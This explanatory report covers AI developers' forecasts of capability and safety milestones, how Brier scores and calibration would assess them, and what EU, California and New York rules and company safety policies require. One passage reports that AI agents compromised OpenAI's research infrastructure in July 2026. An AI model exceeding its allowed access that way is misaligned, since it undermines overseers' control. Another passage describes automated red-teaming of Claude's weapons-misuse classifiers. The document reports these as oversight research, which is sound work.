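# AI developers' forecasts of capability and safety milestones, and whether anyone tracks their accuracy

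## What counts as a forecast and how one is scored

AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, often make public statements about the future of their technology. Executives and researchers at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind say when models will match human experts, when a dangerous ability might appear, or when a safety measure will be ready. Governments and investors plan around these statements, so it matters how earlier ones turned out. Meteorologists have had a standard way of checking predictions since 1950, but it works only on statements of a particular form.

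A forecast is a statement, made before anyone knows the outcome, of how likely an event is by a given date. Scoring one requires a defined event, a date, a probability and a judge. The judge uses resolution criteria, which are rules agreed in advance for deciding whether the event happened.

In March 2025 the AI developer Anthropic sent the White House its recommendations for a national AI plan. In the announcement, Anthropic wrote, "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". The announcement lists four properties of powerful AI: intellectual ability at or above that of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use of every digital interface a remote worker has, independent work on tasks lasting up to weeks, and control of physical equipment through digital connections. This gives a loosely defined event and a rough date, but "early 2027" could end in April or in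 June, and Anthropic proposed no test for matching a Nobel laureate. It also gave no probability and named nobody to judge whether the forecast came true.

Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, an essay from a nonprofit AI safety group, supplies the missing parts. It takes powerful AI to mean systems that could, with little or no human help, carry out AI research and development, do the remote part of scientific research inside most companies in most relevant fields, and do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. On this reading, the prediction is clearly false if AI obviously cannot do any of these by the start of July 2027. The essay's guess at the probability is about 50%, and it suggests that AI company employees could fairly easily judge whether AI meets the first criterion. This is an outsider's reconstruction, and the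 essay invites correction. It does not specify how to score the prediction if AI automates AI research and little else.

### Words in place of probabilities

The 50% is the least reliable part of that repair, because Anthropic and its staff have worded the same view in several ways. In the formal submission behind the announcement, Anthropic (2025) wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". The announcement cites *Machines of Loving Grace*, in which Amodei, the company's chief executive, wrote only that it could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer. Three months after the submission, Clark (2025), an Anthropic co-founder, told a US House committee that powerful AI "could be buildable" by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research reads "we expect" as above 50% and "could" as perhaps 25%, and it uses "plausible" for something like 25% too. Other readers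 might pick quite different numbers, and psychologists have measured how much such readings vary.

In a classic case from 1951, the CIA's Office of National Estimates wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia within the year was a "serious possibility". According to Collins in *Words of estimative probability*, Sherman Kent, who helped run the office, took the phrase to mean about 65%. When Kent asked the members of the office's own board, they gave figures from 20% to 80%.

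Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested how 924 members of the public interpret words such as "likely". Participants read sentences from US intelligence reports and gave the range of probabilities they thought each one meant. The researchers compared each answer with the official American definitions, under which "likely" means 55–80% and "very unlikely" means 5–20%. If someone answers 1–15% for "very unlikely", the two ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together, an overlap of about 53%. The average overlap was 32% for people who saw only the words and 66% for people who saw the numbers in brackets beside them. A link to a table of definitions barely helped (39%), and fewer than half of the people who had the link opened it. This suggests that putting the number in the sentence works much better than adding a glossary at the back of a policy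 document.

A larger but less controlled exercise produced similar results. Kucharski's *CAPphrase*, an open dataset from 2026, contains the numerical probabilities that more than 5,000 people assigned to 19 phrases in an online quiz. "Realistic possibility" produced the widest spread, according to the accompanying essay, *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, although British officials define it as 40–50%. Participants split almost evenly on whether "could happen" or "might happen" was more probable. They were volunteers, so their averages may not apply to other groups, but the disagreement among them is hard to dismiss. Readers may not notice this disagreement. The literature reviews that *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* discusses suggest that each person interprets a word like "likely" fairly consistently but differently from other people, though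 some studies dispute that individuals are consistent.

People also use "can", "could" and "possible" for the far end of a range. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, describes experiments in which people learn that a set of batteries lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours and then complete the sentence "a battery can last…". They tend to choose 3.5 hours, even when only 5–10% of the batteries lasted that long. On that reading, "could come as early as 2026" gives the earliest date the speaker takes seriously, and the chance of it might be 5%. Teigen also sets out the official scales of probability terms used by the European Food Safety Authority, the UN's climate panel and NATO, and none of them has an entry for "could", "plausible" or "we expect".

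One argument for stating forecasts in words is that an exact percentage can suggest a calculation that nobody made. Teigen cites a principle that an estimate should be no more precise than the uncertainty allows. But a range such as 40–60% can also follow that principle, and a scorer can use its midpoint. Hedged language also shields the speaker from blame for mistakes, which benefits only the speaker.

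### Targets, promises, thresholds and measurements

Many dated statements about AI are not forecasts, and scoring them as forecasts would be unfair to the people who made them. Anthropic's submission contains both kinds of statement about electricity. It projected that by 2027 training a single frontier model would need computing clusters drawing about five gigawatts. That is a forecast of a measurable quantity, and it lacks only a probability and a judge. The submission also urged the government to aim for 50 additional gigawatts for the AI industry by the same year. That is a target, a result that someone will try to reach by a date, so building only 20 gigawatts would not mean that anyone had predicted badly.

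Targets and forecasts are easiest to confuse when a company sets the target for itself. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it was aiming for an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern*, chief executive Sam Altman added, "We may totally fail at this goal". The Information nevertheless reported the dates as a "very specific prediction" by Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, while Redwood Research found it unclear to what extent they were a prediction or an ambition. A stated probability would have removed the ambiguity. If a company aims for March 2028 and puts its chance of success at 40%, it has issued both a target and a forecast, and missing the date would not count heavily against the forecast.

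OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September progress report on those goals, includes several other kinds of statement alongside the target. One is a promise to slow or stop developing or deploying systems that OpenAI cannot sufficiently safeguard. An outsider can check such a promise by looking at what the company did when the condition arose. Another is a capability threshold, a level of model ability at which a developer's safety framework (its published policy for managing severe risks) calls for stronger safeguards. The report describes one in use. On August 7, 2026, early evidence suggested that OpenAI's Astra model might have "critical" cyberattack abilities under the company's framework, and OpenAI moved work on Astra into higher-security research environments. A threshold has the form "if the model can do X, then we will do Y". It doesn't specify when X will happen or how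 likely it is, so a developer can publish dozens of thresholds without making a forecast, such as "a 30% chance that our next model crosses the line by June".

The same document contains measurements. By mid-August, for example, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour. Such figures describe the present, but people can use them to settle an earlier forecast or extrapolate from them to make a new one.

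### The Brier score

Suppose a developer has published proper forecasts and the dates have passed. The usual summary is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Here *n* is the number of forecasts, *p* is the probability that the forecaster stated, and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. An invented forecast record, meaning a dated list of forecasts with their outcomes, might look like this with the dates and events left out:

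| Stated probability | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | happened | 0.01 |
| 0.7 | happened | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | did not happen | 0.36 |
| 0.3 | did not happen | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | happened | 0.64 |

The gaps sum to 1.19, which divided by five gives 0.238. Someone who knew nothing and said 50% every time would score 0.25, so this forecaster did only slightly better. More than half of the penalty comes from the one event the forecaster thought improbable. Scores from different sources are comparable only if they use the same scale. Brier's original version runs from 0 to 2, but *Classifier Calibration* (2021) notes that half of that quantity is now commonly called the Brier score too. On the original scale, this record scores 0.476.

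Anthropic's sentence gives no probability, so its score depends on the one a reader assumes. If powerful AI does not arrive in time, the formula gives a penalty of about 0.06 for an assumed probability of 25%, 0.25 for 50%, and 0.64 for 80%.

The squaring looks arbitrary but does a job. Take a forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance, and suppose the penalty were the plain gap between forecast and outcome. Saying 70% would cost 0.42 on average, while saying 100% would cost only 0.30, so the rule would pay people to exaggerate. With squared gaps, if the true chance is *p* and the forecaster says *x*, the average penalty works out as

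$$(x-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The second term does not depend on what the forecaster says, and the first is zero only when *x* equals *p*. The expected penalty is 0.21 for the honest forecast of 70% and 0.30 for a forecast of 100%. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if no other answer beats the honest one on average, and strictly proper if every other answer does worse, as defined in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023). The Brier score is strictly proper, which *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) proves. Counting how often the forecaster was on the right side of 50% is proper but not strictly proper, because 51% and 99% then get the same score. The main alternative to Brier, the logarithmic score, is also strictly proper but penalizes confident mistakes far more heavily. A forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty.

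The leftover term *p*(1 − *p*) is large for toss-ups and small for near-certainties, so a forecaster can get a good score by answering only easy questions. Two companies' Brier scores are therefore comparable only if both answered the same questions, or if someone adjusts for the difference in difficulty.

Many AI predictions are about a date instead of a yes-or-no event. The standard approach is to give a probability for each of several dates. In a scenario where AI is speeding up research engineers about threefold by June 2026, Redwood Research gives powerful AI a 15% chance of arriving by early 2027, 25% by mid-2028 and 50% by the start of 2031. Each of these is an ordinary yes-or-no forecast, and the first comes due years before the last. If the systems arrived in 2029, the outcomes would be no, no and yes, and the penalties, which are the squared gaps between probability and outcome,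 would be about 0.02, 0.06 and 0.25. If the June 2026 condition failed, none of the forecasts would be scored. Adding up the squared gaps over ever more closely spaced dates leads to the continuous ranked probability score, which *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) includes among the strictly proper rules. A bare "by early 2027" or a single median date gives a scorer only one point on the curve of cumulative probability over time.

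### Calibration and short records

A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise at other levels. People usually mean calibration when they ask whether they can take a company's probabilities at face value. But it is easy to be calibrated without knowing anything about the individual events. If half the events on a list happen, a forecast of 50% for each one is perfectly calibrated.

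For this reason statisticians split the score. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) describes the two parts as calibration, which is how close the forecasts are to the observed frequencies, and refinement, which is how informatively they sort events into groups. Suppose five of ten events happen. One forecaster says 50% for all ten and scores 0.25. Another says 80% for five events, four of which happen, and 20% for the other five, one of which happens. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second scores 0.16, and the whole difference comes from refinement. A developer that gave every milestone the same probability could therefore pass a calibration test without helping governments plan.

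Neither part means much with only a handful of forecasts. In the invented record of five, changing the last outcome alone would cut the score from 0.238 to 0.118. If events are independent, a calibrated forecaster who says 70% ten times will see five or fewer of them happen about 15% of the time, and might well be called overconfident. An overconfident forecaster can also look calibrated. If the "70%" events really have a 50% chance, seven or more of the ten will still happen about 17% of the time. But with a hundred forecasts at 70%, a calibrated forecaster would see 50 or fewer of the events happen less than 0.01% of the time.

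That arithmetic is too favorable to AI forecasts, because they tend to succeed or fail together. If progress in training methods stalls for a year, or chips run short, a company's predictions about coding, biology and robotics may all miss at once. A hundred such forecasts could provide only as much information as a dozen independent ones. Redwood Research therefore warns against concluding much from one failed 50% prediction, though it also argues that the people who made the prediction should admit the miss. It also asks for intermediate predictions, which would lengthen the record and allow a partial judgment sooner.

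### When the forecaster also does the work

Unlike a weather forecaster, an AI developer forecasting its own models can affect the outcome. It can assign more people to the work, quietly narrow the milestone, or declare the milestone met before the work is finished.

OpenAI's account of last summer shows that the company has considerable control over which of its milestones slip. On July 20, 2026, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. A decision like that can push a milestone past its date however good the original forecast was. When the company restricted Astra in August, the computing power going to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% within a week, and other models took up about 85% of the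 computing power Astra lost.

This undermines the argument above for honest reporting, because the proof that the Brier score rewards honesty assumes the forecaster can't change the true probability. A company that can change it scores best by announcing a probability near 0% or 100% and then making the outcome match, which brings the penalty close to zero. The easiest way to do this is to forecast the launch of a product that is already finished. An excellent score may therefore be evidence of good project management more than of foresight.

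The meaning of the forecast event can also change. OpenAI's goal for September 2026 was a research "intern", which could describe a wide range of ability. In March 2026 The Decoder quoted Pachocki describing it as a system that could take on tasks that would occupy a person for a few days. The September report uses much the same standard, adding that the tasks are well defined and that the system works under human direction, and OpenAI declares the goal met "according to our measurements". This consistency counts in the company's favour. OpenAI may also have had a precise internal definition from the start, but outsiders cannot score the forecast against a definition they have not seen. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention, and judges could disagree about whether needing that much help on a day's work disqualifies the system,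 since human interns need help too.

Developers hold most of the evidence needed to score their forecasts. OpenAI's success rates come from its own researchers' tasks, graded by an AI classifier that the company runs. Redwood Research sees a similar difficulty with Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027, which does not require it to be on sale by then. If a developer kept such a system for internal use, the public could be late to learn whether the prediction had come true.

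A developer's forecasts about itself still have value, because the company knows its plans, its unreleased models and its computing budget, and for some questions no outsider comes close. But resolution criteria matter more than usual for these forecasts, as does having a judge from outside the company with access to the data. It also helps to have well-informed outsiders answer the same question at the same time, since a company that beats them on its own milestones has at least shown that it knows something they do not. Safety pauses are harder to handle. A developer could make its forecast conditional, such as a 60% chance by March 2028 provided that no safety pause lasts longer than a month, so that stopping for safety would not count against its record. A judge would also need to rule on whether the condition was met, or the developer could call any delay of more than a month a safety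 pause after the fact.

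## What company policies and laws require

The clearest legal duty to forecast AI capabilities comes from the European Union. Its AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risk" of their most capable general-purpose models, roughly the risk of harm on a very large scale. A Code of Practice drafted by independent experts fills in the details. *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (Farrell and Emborg, 2024) describes the Code as voluntary, but a company that signs it can use it to show that it complies with the Act.

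*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* asks each signatory for a safety framework that sorts the risks from its models into tiers, usually by capability. Under Measure 1.1(2)(c), the framework must include "estimates of timelines when Signatories reasonably foresee that they will have a model" above the highest tier that any of their existing models has reached. For example, a company whose models have reached only the second of four tiers for cyberattack risk must estimate when it will have a model above that tier. The company may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it may draw on forecasts and surveys produced with other companies. It must also justify the estimate, including its assumptions and uncertainties.

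Most of the relevant companies have accepted this duty. The Code had 29 signatories in February 2026, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, according to the compliance newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026). Elon Musk's xAI signed the safety chapter, according to a copy of the Commission's signatory page at AI for Less Suffering. A signatory has to confirm its framework at least two weeks before it puts a model with systemic risk on the European market. So any of these companies that sells such a model in Europe should by now have written down when it expects to pass its next tier.

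### Scoring a European timeline

A range of dates is hard to score if the company doesn't say how likely the range is to be right. Suppose a company writes that it will pass its current cyberattack tier between early 2027 and mid-2028, and does so in September 2028. The company might have meant the range to hold nine times out of ten or only half the time, and the miss counts much more heavily against the forecast in the first case. A distribution avoids this problem because it gives a probability for each date. The Code allows either form, and a company that doesn't want its forecasts scored will presumably choose the range.

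The company also defines the tiers and decides which one a model has reached. It has some incentive to find that its latest model falls just short, because each tier requires additional costly safeguards. There may also be long periods when nobody can tell whether a model has reached a tier. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), its safety framework until February 2026, the company had to treat a model as over a threshold whenever it could not show that the model was safely below it. That month, Anthropic (2026) concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 model could not yet automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". A forecast of when a model will cross a threshold therefore needs to specify how to treat months in which the company is unsure.

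Outsiders may never see the European estimates. Signatories must give an unredacted copy of their framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, within five business days of confirming it, but the Office has to protect commercial secrets in what it receives. Under one recital, the Office will also understand information about future developments as "subject to change". That is fair for company plans, but it also gives companies an easy excuse for failed forecasts.

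Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains no timeline for reaching a higher level of risk. This is weak evidence about what the company has told the AI Office, because Anthropic uses separate documents to address legal requirements that go beyond the policy.

### The proposal to pool forecasts

The AI Office chairs a taskforce of signatories that discusses how to apply the Code. Its third meeting, on March 27, 2026, dealt partly with how to estimate when models will reach higher levels of capability, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how well people predict, presented the idea of having companies answer forecasting questions twice a year and pooling the answers anonymously. Signatories asked how this would affect their compliance.

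Under the Code, a company may take pooled forecasts into account, but the estimate in its framework has to concern its own models. An industry-wide median does little to predict when a particular company, such as Mistral, will pass its next tier. A company that copied the pooled date into its framework would still have to explain why that date applied to its own models.

Each signatory defines its own tiers, so estimates from Google and OpenAI may concern quite different events. Pooling estimates through a shared questionnaire would solve this, because the questionnaire would need shared definitions. Companies might also give franker estimates anonymously, since their lawyers may worry about where a private timeline could turn up.

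But anonymity would also hide which companies forecast well. Suppose three companies give an event probabilities of 20%, 50% and 80%, and the event happens. If the penalty is the squared gap between forecast and outcome, the companies' penalties are 0.64, 0.25 and 0.04, an average of 0.31. The pooled forecast of 50% has a penalty of 0.25. Under this rule, an averaged forecast never has a higher penalty than the average of the individual penalties, so the pool could build up a respectable record while one member was badly wrong year after year. The organisers could reduce the problem by privately sending each company its own score, but governments would still not know which companies' forecasts to trust.

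It is not publicly known whether the companies ever began answering. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* describes the next meeting, on July 17, 2026. The AI Office talked about monitoring how people use models after release, and about clauses that companies might invoke when a competitor deploys a potentially unsafe system. The account does not mention forecasting, but it is only a few paragraphs long and could easily omit an anonymous exercise that went ahead.

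### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic tried to build forecasting into its safety framework before any regulator asked for it. Under the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, tests had to show that a model lacked a dangerous ability and would probably still lack it after a sixfold increase in "effective compute". This measure of training counts improvements in algorithms as well as raw computing power. A new model has six times the effective compute of an old one if it performs as well as the old one would have after six times as much training computation. Anthropic planned to test again after each fourfold increase, so the sixfold buffer would more than cover the gap between tests.

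This required Anthropic to predict the abilities of models that did not exist yet. In an October 2024 review of its first year under the policy, the company acknowledged that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer. It wrote that its techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions", so it had used empirical observations and rough predictions. It judged the danger minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale at the time, but it warned that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

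Anthropic then dropped the requirement. The second version of the policy, published the same month, replaced the sixfold figure with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect a model's capabilities and test results. According to the changelog, the science of testing models was not mature enough to support confident predictions about a precise buffer. That reason is honest, but it also casts doubt on the conclusion the tests were meant to support, because a company that cannot say how far a model is from a threshold will struggle to show that the margin is large enough.

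The revised policy still depended on a forecast. For each model that needed full testing, Anthropic had to judge whether it was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances" in widely accessible ways of improving it after training. The company had to map the threats, run tests, and check that it had drawn out as much of the model's ability as a realistic attacker could. It also had to "make informal forecasts" about how likely more training and better elicitation, such as improved prompting, were to raise the test results before the next full round of testing.

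In a footnote, Anthropic said staff would estimate how much widely available elicitation techniques might improve and how the model would perform on the same tasks when the next round of testing began. It called these open research questions and said it would aim to improve the forecasts until it could rely on them to judge risk.

The second of those estimates is unusually easy to score because it predicts the result of a test that Anthropic already has and would normally run again anyway. The wait is also short, because a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements was enough to call for a new full assessment. A team that forecast 30 test results and reassessed twice a year would have 60 scored forecasts after a year. They would not be fully independent, but that is still far more scored forecasts than anyone has of when AI will match human experts.

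However, the policy did not require staff to write down probabilities or compare old forecasts with new results. They would probably have needed that comparison to improve the forecasts, so they may well have made it informally.

### A threshold that expectations can meet

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. It dropped the request for informal forecasts after each round of tests but gave forecasting a larger role in the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic considers this threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably involve the automation of AI research. To meet the second condition, the company must "observe or expect" a doubled rate of progress and find it plausible that automation accounts for a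 substantial part of the increase.

Doubling the rate means making as much progress in one year as the company would otherwise make in two. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. This is much harder than doubling each researcher's output, because twice the research effort does not necessarily produce twice the progress. Progress must also be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has actually seen without such help over at least three generations of models.

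It took Anthropic several attempts to reach this definition.

| Date | How Anthropic defined the threshold |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Two thresholds: AI that fully automates the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and AI that dramatically accelerates effective scaling |
| February 2026 | AI that compresses two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
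| April 2026 | The doubling applies to AI capabilities overall, not to researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | A steady or slowing pace does not count, even if progress would be far slower without AI |

A 2025 prediction of when Anthropic would reach the higher of its two thresholds would have been hard to score a year later, because the threshold no longer existed in the same form. The European timelines could become hard to score too if a company redefines its tiers. Anthropic has been open about the changes and concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The company announced that it had crossed the threshold only four months after the July revision made it harder to cross, which weakens the suspicion that the revision was made for convenience.

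In August, Anthropic still held in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its models had not reached the threshold, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode about the dispute. By early November, the company's investor prospectus warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 6, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already. She relied on the words "observe or expect" and on a new investigation by METR, the AI risk assessment nonprofit where she works.

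Anthropic amended the prospectus on November 10 to say that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold" (Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, in the system card for its new Claude Mythos 5.2 model, Anthropic had concluded that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card assessed a single model while the prospectus described where the company's research was heading.

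It makes sense for a safety policy to act on forecasts, because nobody can measure a year's progress until the year is over, and by then the stronger safeguards might be a year late. But if a forecast alone can trigger the safeguards, the accuracy of the company's forecasts matters a great deal. Zinner's quotation gives no date by which the doubling should appear and no probability that it will. The policy also has no procedure for recording that the expectation was wrong if effective compute grows only 27-fold over the following year, which is one and a half times the normal rate in Anthropic's example.

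Outside evidence suggests that the expectation was reasonable. According to Rodriguez, METR's best guess was that in October Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on tasks that are easy to measure. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. But it thought the true rate could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier one, a range that includes both a clear miss and a clear pass. The policy also requires a slightly different comparison from this year-on-year one.

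Other parts of the policy depend on forecasts about competitors. Anthropic promises to delay development as needed if it has developed or "will imminently develop" a model that crosses the automated research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. The delay would last until Anthropic could make a strong argument that it had contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. A second promise applies if every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make strong arguments for safety. Anthropic defines neither "soon" nor "imminently". In the prospectus, "imminently" turned out to mean about a week, but a company could use the word two years ahead without obviously being wrong.

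### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and two state laws

In the December 2023 draft of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it would forecast how risks were likely to develop, so that it had time to prepare safety and security measures. The version it adopted in April 2025 concentrates on what models can already do. Staff test whether a model has reached "High" or "Critical" capability in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and the result determines which safeguards the company needs. OpenAI can run this system without estimating when a model will reach the next threshold, as it did with Astra last August, but it will then have less time to prepare.

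Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, included a safety margin similar to Anthropic's buffer. The company planned "early warning evaluations" to flag any model that might reach a critical level of capability before the next round of tests. It aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning, which is further training on particular tasks. Setting the threshold for a warning requires an estimate of how much a model could improve between rounds. The next round would show whether the estimate was right, but the framework included no commitment to record how often such estimates were right.

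American state laws require less than the European Code. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework describing how they define and assess capability thresholds, apply safeguards, use outside assessors, and manage risks from models they use only internally. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law does not require developers to estimate when a model will cross a threshold, though they could include forecasts in any of these documents.

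SB 53 may discourage companies from promising to forecast. It requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a company that added a promise to forecast its next threshold and publish its forecasting record would make a voluntary practice a legal duty, while leaving the promise out carries no penalty. Anthropic keeps its SB 53 compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which gives it more freedom to experiment with the policy.

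New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, does not require capability forecasts either. Hochul and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought it close to California's law, with faster reporting of safety incidents and a new oversight office.

### Checking old forecasts

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and each one must also review earlier reports and decisions. The policy requires this review to cover changes in how the company reduces risk, decisions to use new models internally between reports, and changes to its safety goals, including any it missed. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) is a public archive of those goals and their target dates. The review does not have to cover earlier expectations about capabilities, so Anthropic's next report could discuss a missed security deadline at length and leave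 out whether progress had doubled as the company expected in November.

Outside reviewers have no duty to fill this gap. The policy asks them to comment on whether a Risk Report contains enough information, whether its reasoning is sound, where they disagree, and how Anthropic could reduce risk further. A reviewer could point out under "reasoning" that last year's forecast was wrong, but could also do everything the policy asks without looking it up. About once a year, a third party also checks whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures, but this check excludes "substantive outcomes".

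It is also unclear whether the November determination requires an outside review. Anthropic must arrange one when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model the company has concluded crosses the automated research threshold. The determination is based on future models, and Anthropic does not think that Mythos 5.2 has crossed the threshold. On a literal reading, the company can therefore meet the threshold without having a model that triggers the review. Anthropic can still commission one voluntarily, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company, can request one.

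The European Code requires signatories to reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months after a model goes on the market. They check whether their procedures suit the risks, given how they expect to develop and use models over the following year, and whether they have followed those procedures. The assessment Samwald and colleagues describe also does not include comparing old timelines with what happened, though a careful company might conclude that a framework with a badly wrong timeline is no longer adequate.

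The AI Office is better placed than anyone else to make that comparison. Signatories must keep their estimates up to date and send the Office each new version of the framework, with a date, a version number and an explanation of what changed and why. Over a few years, officials should accumulate dated estimates from most of the leading developers, along with the assumptions behind them. They could score the estimates that include probabilities and at least note which ranges turned out to be wrong. To do this properly, they would need to judge each forecast against the original tier definitions and score early estimates as well as final ones. If they scored only the final ones, a company could appear accurate by revising its date a few weeks before each release. The safety chapter does not require the Office to compile a record of how accurate the forecasts were.

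Companies may also do more forecasting in private than their policies require. METR's staff examined internal data at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and METR lists forecasts of future models' metrics among the material they saw. Anthropic was therefore making such forecasts two years after it dropped the sixfold buffer. The public cannot tell how accurate these forecasts have been. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because, the company said, the information could help other AI developers move faster. Anthropic may already compare its forecasts with results, but its policy, the Code's framework assessment and the two state laws would not require it to report how accurate they were.

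## Safety goals with published dates, and their outcomes

Anthropic has been more willing to publish dates for its safety work than for the arrival of new capabilities. Since February 2026 it has published a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a web page of goals for security, safeguards against misuse, alignment (making models behave as intended) and policy. Every goal has a target date, and for several Anthropic also said how confident it was of meeting them. It set eight goals that February, and five now have outcomes. The record is short, but no other developer seems to have published one like it.

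### How the Roadmap works

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to maintain the Roadmap, report whether it achieves the goals and set new ones when it does, but does not require the company to achieve them. When it introduced the Roadmap, Anthropic described the goals as public and nonbinding, and said it would openly grade its own progress. All full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the full text. The public gets a redacted version, partly so that attackers don't learn too much about the company's defences.

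Anthropic states its confidence in words: it was "highly confident" of some goals and had "moderate confidence" in others, and it sometimes explained why. For a goal about finding weaknesses in Anthropic's own safeguards, *Previous goals*, the company's archive of old versions, says Anthropic had a technical approach that it believed should work, but that progress on a research problem may be hard to predict.

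The company can change a goal at any time, though it promises to "strive to avoid" making goals easier just because it can't carry them out. When it finishes a goal or changes it substantially, it moves the old text to the archive and adds a dated entry to a log on the Roadmap page. Without such a log, a company could edit a missed deadline on its website and appear to have been on time. The log had 12 entries by October 19, 2026.

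In May, Anthropic moved a deadline to September 30 and recorded the new date in the page's log, but the goal itself showed September 15. When the company changed the goal to match in July, readers could see from the May log entry that it was fixing a typo, not extending the deadline by two weeks.

### What happened to the goals

The table covers the five February goals that have outcomes, along with the follow-up goals that grew out of them.

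| Goal | First target date | Stated confidence | Change | Outcome reported by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch ambitious security research projects | April 1, 2026 | High | None | Done by April 2 |
| Follow-up: first phase of a secure research environment | May 15, 2026 | None given | Moved to September 30 | "Broadly achieved" |
| Follow-up: prototype for proving which model produced an output | September 30, 2026 | None given | Renamed | Achieved |
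| Write an internal report on data retention | April 1, 2026 | High | None | Done March 29 |
| Follow-up: set a new data retention goal or announce that there won't be one | May 11, 2026 | None given | None | Announced on May 5 that there won't be one |
| Publish a policy roadmap | July 1, 2026 | None given | None | Met by a framework dated June |
| Uphold Claude's Constitution | October 1, 2026 | High for some parts, moderate for others | Reworded in July | Retired October 19, partly met |
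| Build world-class internal red-teaming | January 1, 2027 | Moderate | None | Done October 6, 2026 |

Most of these goals appear to have been met, but several are judgment calls. Anthropic promised to choose and begin its security projects by April 1, and reported in its log that it had done so by April 2. Perhaps it finished on time and updated the page a day later. The data retention report is internal, so outsiders must rely on the company's statement that it exists, although lying about it would be risky because many employees could find out.

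The policy goal was to propose ways to manage AI risks globally, with requirements that become stricter as the risks grow. Anthropic (2026) counts its *Advanced AI Framework* as meeting the goal. The framework would impose testing, independent evaluation and six-monthly risk reports on companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Most judges would probably agree that it meets the goal, although it is written mainly for the US federal government and lists options for blocking dangerous models instead of recommending one.

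The red-teaming goal has the best evidence. Red-teaming means attacking your own system to find its weaknesses. Here the targets were classifiers, filters meant to stop people from using Claude to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic already paid outsiders for successful attacks through a bug bounty, and it wanted an internal method at least as good as all the participants together. It built an automated system and compared it with bounties that ran from April 20 to September 11, 2026, using eight questions and three generations of classifiers. According to Anthropic, the system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 question-classifier pairs and matched it in the other. The system took one or two days, while the bounties took weeks or months.

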